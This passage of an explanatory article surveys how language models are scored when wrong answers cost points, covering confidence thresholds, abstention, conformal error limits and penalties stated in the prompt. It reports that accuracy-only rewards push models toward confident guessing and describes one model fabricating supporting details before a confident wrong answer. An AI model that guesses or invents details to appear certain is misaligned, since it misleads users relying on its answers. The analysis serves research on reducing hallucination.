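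*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which a right answer to an ordinary clue adds the clue's dollar value to a contestant's score and a wrong answer subtracts it. Jurayj and colleagues say that the wagers in the show's last round, Final Jeopardy, inspired the name. Ordinary clues are a closer match, because contestants can read the clue and then choose not to answer. In Final Jeopardy, they wager before seeing the clue and then have to answer.

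IBM's question-answering system Watson faced this choice about fifteen years earlier. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe how each component attached a confidence to its output, and a machine-learning method combined these into one score that Watson used to decide whether to press the buzzer. Their target was to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% accuracy, in three seconds or less. If each answer wins or loses one point, a system at exactly those figures earns an average of 0.42 points per clue.

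They also drew curves for two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all clues right, one with perfect confidence estimates and one with estimates that carry no information. If each answers the half of the clues it is most confident about, the first gets 80% of them right and the second gets 40%. At Jeopardy odds, the first system scores 0.30 points per clue. The second scores −0.10 and would do best by never buzzing.

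In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) put Watson's default threshold near the theoretical break-even of 50%, because that should maximize the expected score. Simulations favoured a slightly lower threshold, since staying silent gives the opponents a better chance to score. But Watson was slightly overconfident around 50%, and many of its wrong answers at that confidence revealed the right one, so the team thought 50% may have been prudent.

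Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing could change greatly near the end of a game. If only a wrong answer could endanger its lead, Watson didn't buzz, however high its confidence. A contestant about to fall hopelessly behind should buzz even with a poor answer. The show's rules fixed the penalty in dollars, but Watson's strategy was meant to win the game, which sometimes called for a different threshold than maximizing winnings. The system Ferrucci (2013) describes beat two human champions in January 2011, in a match broadcast a month later.

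### R1-32B pulls ahead when errors cost a point

At Exam odds, R1-32B and s1-32B scored about the same. At Jeopardy odds, both models scored much higher with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered every question, and R1-32B did substantially better than s1-32B at the larger budgets. A similar gap appeared at High-Stakes odds with high thresholds. Two models that look equal on a conventional test can therefore differ a lot in how safe they are to use.

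The tie at Exam odds depends on the 8,000-token limit, though. Muennighoff and colleagues report AIME 2024 accuracies of 72.6% for the distilled R1 model and 56.7% for s1-32B, and DeepSeek's evaluations of its distilled models allow 32,768 tokens. With enough room to reason, R1-32B also leads when the models must answer every question. Some of its low-confidence answers at 8,000 tokens may therefore come from problems it would have solved with more tokens. If so, the threshold is partly detecting unfinished reasoning, which is useful to a user with a fixed budget but isn't the same as detecting mistakes.

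Jurayj and colleagues ask researchers to report a model's best score at Jeopardy odds as well as the usual score at Exam odds. This adds little work, since the same run supplies both scores. But anyone who tries 76 budgets and several thresholds on 30 problems, then reports the highest score, will tend to pick a setting that happened to do well on those problems. Choosing the setting on other problems first would avoid this.

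### Does a high threshold mean the model is overconfident?

If both models' confidence were calibrated, the right threshold at Jeopardy odds would be 0.5, and 0.95 would throw away answers worth giving. Jurayj and colleagues mainly compare 0.95 with 0, so the success of the 0.95 threshold can't settle whether the models are overconfident.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.95 improves the Jeopardy score whenever fewer than half of the withheld answers are right. This can happen with a calibrated model. Suppose it has 12 answers below 0.95: eight with a confidence of 0.2 and four with a confidence of 0.8. On average, 1.6 of the first group and 3.2 of the second are right, or 4.8 out of 12. Withholding all 12 gains 2.4 points. A threshold of 0.5 would withhold only the first group and gain 4.8 points, twice as much.

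The informative comparison is between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.5. If 0.95 still scores higher, fewer than half of the answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.95 are right, so the model is overconfident in that range. On 30 problems, only a handful of answers may fall there.

Overconfidence is also likely because the score measures how firmly the reasoning already written determines the answer. Once a model has written that the total is 204, it will probably repeat 204 with a probability near 1, even if the earlier steps were wrong. A low score is therefore a good sign that the model has not settled on an answer, but a high score is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

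Training may add to the problem. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, show why rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards certainty. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If the model gives A with probability u and B otherwise, its chance of a reward is

0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u,

which is highest at u = 1. Training therefore favours complete certainty about an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. If the reward were based on the Brier score instead, the expected penalty would be

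0.7(1 − u)² + 0.3u²,

which is lowest at u = 0.7, the true probability. The difference matters for questions that the model can't fully resolve. If it could learn every answer perfectly, both rewards would lead to the same result. DeepSeek trained R1-32B to imitate worked examples and did not reward it directly for correct answers, so this effect could only have reached it through its teacher.

### How much thirty problems can show

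A model that gets half of 30 problems right has an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. Differences of a few points between two models or two budgets therefore mean very little, and penalties make this worse. If the same model answers everything at Jeopardy odds, each problem scores +1 or −1, and the standard error of its average score is about 0.18.

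Even a large improvement is hard to establish, as the invented example above shows. Net utility nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.37. If the first six answers stay the same, the score rises by a point on seven problems, falls by a point on two and doesn't change on the other 21. The average gain is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.10, so chance alone could plausibly explain it.

AIME 2024, with 30 problems, is far too small to evaluate a model at High-Stakes odds. One error lowers the average score by 20/30, or 0.67, and cancels twenty right answers. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that a model's accuracy exceeds the break-even of 95.2%, because showing this with 95% confidence takes about 62 released answers without an error.

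Testing at 76 budgets doesn't make up for the missing data. A model's reasoning at 2,000 tokens is mostly the same text as its reasoning at 1,900, so neighbouring points on the curve tend to share their errors. The curve can therefore look smooth even when it is based on very few problems.

The choice of reasoning path adds more noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine smaller models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Temperature 0 removes the random choices but leaves a single reasoning path per problem, which may not be typical of the model. Averaging many runs would fix that, but the average would still be over the same 30 problems.

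Some models may also have seen the problems before. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that the text of AIME 2024 problems is partly present in training data, and that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. Muennighoff and colleagues removed overlapping questions from their own 1,000 examples, but they started from a model someone else had already trained, which may have seen the problems. A memorized answer is likely to be right and confident, so contamination would make confidence look like a better guide to correctness than it would be on new problems.

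None of this suggests that the main result is false. R1-32B's advantage at Jeopardy odds appears over a range of large budgets, and it appears again at High-Stakes odds. But the study is better evidence that the scoring rule can change a comparison than it is of the size of the gap between these two models.

### Longer answers and the price of tokens

AIME is convenient for this method because all its answers have three digits, as Jurayj and colleagues note. When answers vary in length, longer ones tend to score lower, and this can determine which answers the system releases. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a three-token answer scores 0.97 and passes the 0.95 threshold, while a twelve-token answer scores 0.89 and fails. A model that is certain of the answer may also split its probability between two wordings, such as "Britain" and "the United Kingdom", so that neither passes. Open-ended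 questions therefore need some correction for length and wording, or a different confidence signal.

The three settings also include no penalty for computation. If an extra 4,000 tokens per question raised net utility from 0.20 to 0.37, they would be worth using only if the score deducted less than about 0.04 points per thousand tokens. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such a penalty could encourage higher energy use, and suggest that future work look at when a model should keep reasoning and when it should hand the question to a person.

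Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address part of that question in *Knowing When to Quit*. They score a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, which is the partial-credit form with r in place of τ. At each token, a small network uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. As soon as the estimate drops below r, the model stops and abstains.

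On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a Qwen2.5 model was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative tested. It also kept 92–95% of the token savings of a rule that abstains before reasoning starts. These savings are a by-product, since the scoring still doesn't penalize token use, but they show that a system can often give up early without losing the ability to predict which problems it will solve.

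### Tests with more runs and more questions

*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. They tested models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, choosing models whose training data ended before those problems came out. They ran each model with 64 random seeds and allowed up to 32,000 tokens. Every 1,000 tokens, they made the model write a provisional answer. If its confidence reached the threshold, the model stopped and gave that answer.

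Their confidence score is the lowest token probability in the answer, whereas Jurayj and colleagues use the product of all the token probabilities. The lowest probability is never smaller than the product, so the same threshold is somewhat easier to meet. For a three-token answer, a minimum of 0.99 guarantees a product of at least 0.97.

The table shows results at Jeopardy odds with a confidence threshold of 0.99. The results are averages, in problems or points out of 30. The counts of wrong and withheld answers were calculated from the scores that Nogueira and colleagues report at different penalties.

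| | DeepSeek 14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everything: right / wrong | 14.3 / 15.7 | 22.2 / 7.8 |
| With threshold, 31,000 tokens: right / wrong / withheld | 14.0 / 14.8 / 1.3 | 21.4 / 4.1 / 4.6 |
| Score when answering everything | −1.4 | 14.3 |
| Score with threshold, 31,000 tokens | −0.8 | 17.3 |
| Best score with threshold at any budget | 6.9 (11,000 tokens) | 18.0 (20,000 tokens) |

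The threshold worked well for Phi-4, a reasoning model from Microsoft, removing almost half of the errors while losing less than one right answer. For DeepSeek 14B, a smaller relative of R1-32B, it removed about one error in sixteen. The same threshold can be strict for one model and nearly meaningless for another, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse a value like 0.95 across models.

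In DeepSeek 14B's final result, about half of the released answers are wrong at a nominal confidence of 0.99, which looks like severe overconfidence. However, Nogueira and colleagues included some late answers that never reached the threshold in their cumulative counts, to allow comparison with a full-budget run. If the scores include those answers as well, some of the late errors were below the threshold.

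The effect of the budget is also less encouraging than in the original study. DeepSeek 14B's score peaked at 11,000 tokens and then fell by nearly 8 points, so the answers it added beyond that point were wrong more often than right. By then the model had probably answered most of the problems it could solve, and longer reasoning mainly made it confident in its answers to the rest. Its average confidence kept rising towards 1 after its accuracy had levelled off. Jurayj and colleagues stopped at 8,000 tokens, so they could easily have missed a similar decline in their models, if there is one.

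Gao and colleagues used far more questions, testing four small models on 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options. They read the probability of each option after the model had reasoned, and compared ordinary training for correct answers with training that also rewards a good Brier score. When up to 20% of released answers could be wrong, the share of questions the models could answer was 12 to 38 percentage points higher with the second method. These figures assume the best possible threshold, chosen using the test answers, so a real user would probably gain less. Reasoning was limited to 256 tokens, so the study can't show the effect of a larger budget. It does show that developers can train the confidence a model has after reasoning, and that a poor result with a threshold may reflect the model's training.

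Mathematics may also be a favourable case for longer reasoning, since a model can often check its own steps. On factual questions, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking led to more attempted answers and more hallucinations. In one example, a model's reasoning began with expressions of doubt, then added fabricated supporting details and ended in a confident wrong answer. A threshold on the model's final confidence would probably have accepted that answer.

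## Choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a stated limit

The same confidence threshold worked well for Phi-4 but did almost nothing for DeepSeek 14B, so a user who wants few errors needs a threshold based on the model's own results on labelled questions. In the third way of testing, the user sets the highest selective risk they will tolerate, such as 5%, and the tester looks for the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the risk within that limit.

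The main reasons for setting a limit on the error rate are practical. A hospital may know how often its staff give wrong answers and could require a model to do at least as well, but it would probably struggle to say how many right answers make up for one wrong one. The hospital can also audit a sample of released answers later to check whether the error rate is within the limit.

### Searching for the threshold

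Geifman and El-Yaniv start with m labelled examples that the model was not trained on, and search as follows.

1. Sort the examples by the model's confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle example, and count the errors among the answers at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.

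The third step allows for luck. Suppose n answers clear the threshold and e of them are wrong. The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to e.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, any true error rate above b would produce e or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The value b is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

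If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence then requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 answers. With 30 answers and no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Errors raise the requirement quickly:

| Errors seen | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
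| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 4 | 181 | 89 |

These are counts of released answers. If the threshold releases only 20% of answers, getting 59 of them takes about 295 labelled questions. The observed error rate also has to be well below the limit. For example, four errors in 181 released answers is an error rate of 2.2%, which is barely enough to certify a 5% limit with that many answers.

The 95% confidence level applies to the draw of labelled questions and doesn't guarantee the error rate in any particular batch of answers. A system with a true error rate of exactly 5% makes two or more errors in about a quarter of batches of 20 answers.

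### The price of trying several thresholds

The figures above assume that the tester fixed the threshold in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that only looks safe by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of steps in the search. With 1,000 labelled examples there are 10 steps, so each test uses δ = 0.005, and certifying a 5% limit requires 104 error-free answers instead of 59. This correction may still be too lenient, because the labels determine which thresholds the search visits. Dividing δ by all 1,000 possible thresholds would be more cautious, but would require 194 error-free answers.

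In image-recognition experiments, the error rate on test images was below the calculated bound in all 38 reported results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered for every image. With a 1% limit and 99.9% confidence, it answered for 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Selective risk sometimes rises as the threshold tightens, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers too. A halving search may then fail to find a threshold that meets the limit, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*.

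*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the halving search and the correction. It starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. If the order is fixed in advance, the method can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The starting threshold must admit enough answers to keep the bound within the limit, since a single right answer gives a bound of 95%. With a 15% limit on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN released 85% of the right answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 49% for an earlier method.

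### Ten percent of what?

Some methods, such as that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, instead limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. With a 10% limit, up to 20% of released answers could be wrong at 50% coverage, and all of them could be wrong at 10% coverage.

This share is easier to control because a stricter threshold can never increase it. The method, called conformal abstention, uses conformal risk control, a general technique for setting a threshold from labelled examples. It picks the loosest threshold at which

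(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit,

where n is the number of labelled questions, including those on which the system abstains. With 800 questions and a 10% limit, the threshold can release at most 79 wrong answers. The technique assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so a particular threshold can still exceed the limit.

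Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested a Gemini Pro model on TriviaQA. For one of their confidence scores, they sampled ten more answers and asked the model how many matched its original answer. The table uses 800 labelled questions, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Confidence score | Limit | Wrong, as share of all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
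| Matching answers | 10% | 7.1% | 34.7% | about 20% |
| Log-probability | 10% | 6.2% | 45.6% | about 14% |
| Matching answers | 20% | 14.2% | 88.5% | about 16% |

The first row meets its 10% limit, yet one in five released answers is wrong. That is about the error rate the model had when it answered nearly everything, so the system met the limit mostly by answering less often. The stricter limit didn't make its released answers any more reliable. (With only 200 test questions, the difference between 16% and 20% may be noise.)

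The matching score did better on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with longer answers. With a 5% limit on the error rate, the system answered about 67% of questions using that score and 39% using log-probability. This suggests that agreement between samples is a reasonable substitute when answer length distorts the log-probability.

A limit on the error rate over all questions makes sense if the user cares about the total number of errors reaching them. Someone deciding whether to trust a released answer needs the selective risk. A benchmark that reports "error below 10%" should state which rate this is.

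### Limiting errors among the released answers

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt to get the same kind of guarantee for selective risk. It gives each released answer a value of 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, where α is the limit. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected value is zero or less. The method releases as many answers as it can while the number of errors among the k most confident labelled answers stays at or below αk − 1. With a 5% limit, 20 error-free answers are enough, instead of 59.

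They state a theorem that the error probability of a released answer is then at most α, for any number of labelled questions. A simple case shows that this can't be true in general. If a model is wrong 6% of the time whatever its confidence, no threshold can bring its selective risk down to 5%. But the first 20 labelled answers will all be right with probability 0.94²⁰, or 29%, so the method will release answers at least that often, and 6% of them will be wrong. Only abstaining every time would avoid this. A rule like COIN's gives a weaker guarantee, that the chosen threshold will rarely have a selective risk above the limit.

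Tightening the threshold lowers the total when it rejects a wrong answer but raises it when it rejects a right one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the standard method can fail "arbitrarily badly" in such cases, and derives other guarantees. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that when a tester chooses among m thresholds using n labelled examples, the excess over the limit is at most of the order of √(log m / n). Four times as many examples would therefore halve this bound.

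In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (August 2026), Lin and Dong accept this limitation. Their method uses nearly the same total as LEC but also requires every stricter threshold to pass. They prove only that selective risk ends up at or below the stated limit as the number of labelled questions grows without bound. The proof assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the system keeps releasing some minimum share of answers.

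The experiments used two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice test. There were 1,000 labelled questions and 100 random splits of the data, with the error limit set at 15%. The table averages the results over both models. "Over limit" is the share of splits in which the selective risk on test questions exceeded 15%.

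| Rule | CoQA: coverage | CoQA: over limit | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate, no correction | 58.6% | 64% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| LEC | 49.5% | 25.5% | 62.0% | 19% |
| Lin and Dong | 46.2% | 12.5% | 58.7% | 8% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 39.1% | 2.5% | 51.4% | 1.5% |

On average, 14.3% of the answers that Lin and Dong's rule released on CoQA were wrong, as were 13.8% on MedMCQA. With only 100 labelled questions, the rule exceeded the limit in 26% of CoQA splits and 20% of MedMCQA splits. With a 5% limit, it could not release any answers in 16% of CoQA splits and 22% of MedMCQA splits.

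These results are weak evidence, because some of them contradict each other. One baseline releases the most confident half of the answers. For Llama on MedMCQA, 19.1% of these were wrong, or about 9.6 errors per 100 questions. Lin and Dong's rule uses the same answers and the same ranking but releases 55.3%, so it should release at least as many errors. Its reported error rate of 13.9% gives only 7.7 per 100 questions. The rule as printed also could never release an answer at a 15% limit, because it requires the running total to be at or below about −0.85 from the first answer onwards, and one right answer only brings it to −0.15. Lin and Dong must have run a somewhat different version.

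Their advice to report the share of splits that exceed the limit, as well as the average error rate, is still good. A user who needs a guarantee for the specific threshold they will deploy should prefer the Clopper–Pearson bound, even though the system will then answer fewer questions.

### When the questions change

The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee covers only questions like the labelled ones. Users ask about new subjects, where the same level of confidence can come with a quite different error rate.

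Kamath and colleagues documented this in 2020. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, about 80% were right on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. Their separate classifier raised coverage from 48% to 56% at 80% accuracy. Part of that gain came from 1,600 training examples from a third dataset, different from both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions. Without these examples, coverage was 54%, so training on one kind of unfamiliar question helped somewhat with another.

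Varshney and Baral give a starker example, using a very small language model. At a confidence threshold of 0.68, 15% of the answers it gave were wrong on SQuAD, the dataset it was trained on. At the same threshold, the error rate was 58% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 83% on SearchQA, which uses web snippets.

Both studies used models that are now old and weak, but newer work finds the same basic problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested several confidence scores on changed questions with a 10% error limit. The scores ranked errors almost equally well, but on a small Qwen3 model, using the raw probability of the top answer broke the limit three times as often as using a learned uncertainty score. Ranking errors well was evidently not enough to keep the error rate below the limit. The fewest violations came from certifying one threshold on familiar questions and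 another on deliberately different ones, then using the stricter. The paper reports this as a post hoc finding that needs confirmation.

A transferred threshold can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on the general-knowledge test MMLU released no answers on ARC, a set of science questions, for the Qwen and Gemma models. This prevented errors but made the system useless. Adding 25 labelled questions from the new dataset was not enough to certify a 10% limit, which is consistent with the minimum of 29 calculated above.

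The most encouraging evidence comes from medical summarization, not question answering. *CARE* (2026) limits omissions in medical summaries, and tested thresholds from one dataset on another. The omission measure stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept it well below the limit on their original data, which left room for much of the change between datasets. A similar margin might help in question answering, but it would lead to more abstentions and is not guaranteed to be large enough.

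New labels can be used to reset the threshold, but they don't fix a confidence score that no longer ranks answers well. With such a score, a system may need to abstain on nearly every question to stay within its error limit. In image experiments, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that larger changes in the data moved selective accuracy further below the best achievable level. A threshold calculated from a penalty also depends on confidence meaning the same thing on new questions, so these problems are not a reason to prefer a penalty. Reports of a certified error rate should therefore state which questions it applies to, and each new use needs its own labelled sample.

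### Why a limit and a penalty can disagree

A limit and a penalty can lead to different thresholds even when the tester knows the true accuracy at every confidence level, so there is no sampling error. A 10% limit can give a different threshold from an error penalty of λ = 9, even though the break-even confidence for that penalty is 90%. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, which are sorted into five groups of 20 from most to least confident.

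| Groups released | Right in last group added | Right / wrong in total | Selective risk | Points at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 / 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 2 | 19 of 20 | 39 / 1 | 2.5% | 30 |
| 3 | 17 of 20 | 56 / 4 | 6.7% | 20 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 72 / 8 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 8 of 20 | 80 / 20 | 20% | −100 |

Releasing two groups is best under the penalty and scores 30 points. Releasing four is best under the limit, but scores 0 under the penalty, the same as never answering. The limit applies to the average error rate of the released answers, so the near-perfect first groups offset the weaker ones. The penalty applies to each answer separately, and at λ = 9 the third and fourth groups are not accurate enough to be worth releasing. Releasing the same four groups would be best under the penalty only if λ were between about 0.67 and 4.

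That range depends on the mix of questions. If we add 100 easy questions that the model always gets right, releasing every answer gives 180 right and 20 wrong, an error rate of exactly 10%. The limit now allows the last group, whose answers are wrong 60% of the time, even though those answers haven't changed. With a penalty of 9, the system would still withhold them. On a set of hard questions, the limit may instead rule out answers that a modest penalty would allow.

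A limit on the error rate suits a user who can tolerate a certain rate of errors, such as an office that double-checks a fixed share of its replies. If each wrong answer does separate harm, as in medical advice, a penalty for each wrong answer is a better way to choose the threshold, because correct answers to other patients' easy questions don't make a wrong one acceptable.

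## Stating the penalty in the question and letting the model decide

In the fourth way of testing, the tester states in the question how many points a mistake loses, and the model decides whether to answer. When testers threshold a model's confidence instead, they don't tell the model about the penalty. Stating the penalty requires neither token probabilities nor a labelled sample for setting a threshold, so the method works even with a model that returns only text.

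Kalai and colleagues proposed that mainstream benchmarks state the penalty in the question in their September 2025 preprint, which also surveyed ten benchmarks. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. It introduced the term "open rubric" for stating the scoring in the question, and it calls a question without stated scoring a closed-rubric question.

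### What the model reads

The preprint suggests adding a short instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", where t is the break-even confidence. The instruction then gives the scoring rule as the reason. A mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess even when unsure, as in an exam.

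The preprint gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The 2 is a misprint, since the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* article. A model that used both the threshold and the misprinted penalty would get conflicting guidance. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure gains 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points on average by answering, but the 0.75 threshold requires it to abstain.

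The instruction can also use the partial-credit form from earlier. At t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their experiment because the incentive is easier to understand, although exams for people more often deduct points. A small check with the penalty wording suggested similar performance.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) put penalties in the prompt six months before the preprint. The preprint credits them as a notable exception to the usual practice of not telling the model about penalties. Their "risk-informing" prompt lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asks the model to score as high as possible. Unlike the preprint's wording, it doesn't include the confidence level the points imply, so the model has to work that out.

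### One model for every penalty

The main argument for stating the penalty is that a model that isn't told it must use one level of caution for everybody. OpenAI's guidelines for its models don't specify that level. The *Nature* article notes that the guidelines rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers.

The model from the last example answers 100 questions in five groups of 20. It gets 20, 19, 17, 16 and 8 right, from the most confident group to the least. The table shows its total score under three fixed policies and under one that adjusts to the stated penalty. The last row adds a different model, which gets 85 of the 100 questions right but whose confidence gives no indication of which 15 are wrong.

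| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer all five groups | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Always answer the top four | 72 | 64 | 48 | 0 |
| Always answer the top two | 39 | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| Follow the stated penalty | 80 | 64 | 48 | 30 |
| Different model, follows the stated penalty | 85 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

No fixed policy is best in every column. A developer who doesn't know the penalty has to favour some users over others, and scores on a benchmark with a hidden penalty mostly depend on who guessed it. Once the penalty is in the question, the same model can get the best score available to it in each column.

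According to the preprint, a single model "may be best" across all thresholds if they are explicit, but this isn't guaranteed. The different model in the last row wins at penalties of 0 and 1 because it can answer more questions correctly, and loses at 3 and 9 because it can't separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Stating the penalty means only that one model no longer has to settle on a single level of caution.

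### Behavioural calibration

The preprint calls the ideal response to stated thresholds behavioural calibration. For every threshold t, the model answers if its chance of being right is above t and abstains if it is below. (The printed definition has this backwards, with the model abstaining where its chance is greater than the target.)

Unlike ordinary calibration, which concerns the probabilities a model reports, behavioural calibration concerns only whether it answers. The model therefore doesn't have to produce unnatural statements such as the preprint's example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". Behavioural calibration also avoids the problem that log-probability scores have when a model splits its probability between many correct wordings. Under ordinary calibration, as the *Nature* article points out, a model that gets everything wrong can still have a calibration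 error of zero by reporting 0% confidence each time. To be behaviourally calibrated, that model would have to abstain at every threshold above zero.

Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The evaluator asks the same questions several times, changing the threshold t each time. At each threshold, the proportion of the model's answers that are correct should exceed t, apart from sampling error. This test is too easy on its own, because a model that answers only trivial questions will pass it.

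A stricter check is to take the questions that the model answers at a low threshold but not at a higher one, and measure the share it got right. That share should lie between the two thresholds. In the example above, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 removes the third and fourth groups, where 33 of the 40 answers (82.5%) were right, which is within the range. If 95% had been right, the model would have been too cautious at the higher threshold. If 30% had been right, it should have withheld those answers at the lower threshold too. Reasoning models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the check requires many questions or repeated runs.

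### Why rewrite existing benchmarks?

Researchers have penalized errors in special hallucination tests for years, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that more such tests would change much. In the earlier example of a ten-benchmark leaderboard, abstaining on doubtful questions lowered a model's total by 2 points even though one of the benchmarks penalized errors. If all ten stated a one-point penalty for errors, the same abstentions would raise the total by 160.

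They therefore want to add the instruction to tests that developers already report. The preprint names SWE-bench, and *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, adds AIME and GPQA. This takes fairly little work, since the questions and answer keys stay the same and only the prompt and scoring change. A version with t = 0 would still measure plain accuracy.

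If only one test used an open rubric, a model could abstain on that test and keep guessing on all the others. It would then still guess whenever a question states no penalty, and most questions from users state none. Changing the main benchmarks would at least stop them from rewarding guesses on such questions.

### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* article includes an experiment on whether different ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, the team put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The code documentation, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which one the team used.) GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

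The method they tested is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

Each model ran with and without this check, first on the questions alone and then with a stated reward for abstaining that corresponded to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. At a penalty of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead received a prompt to choose the better of its two answers. The table shows the average points per question at penalties of 0 and 1.

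| Model | Closed rubric, λ = 0 | Closed rubric, λ = 1 | Open rubric, λ = 0 | Open rubric, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
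| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (first column) by 3 to 13 points per 100 questions, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would leave the check out. With open rubrics, the check raised the score of all four models at all four penalties. All the differences in the table are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 in each case).

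Stating the penalty also changed how the models behaved without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold went up. At a penalty of 0, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which left it 3 points behind Grok 4 instead of 12, so most of its apparent lack of knowledge on the ordinary test was due to caution.

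### How much of this comes from stating the penalty?

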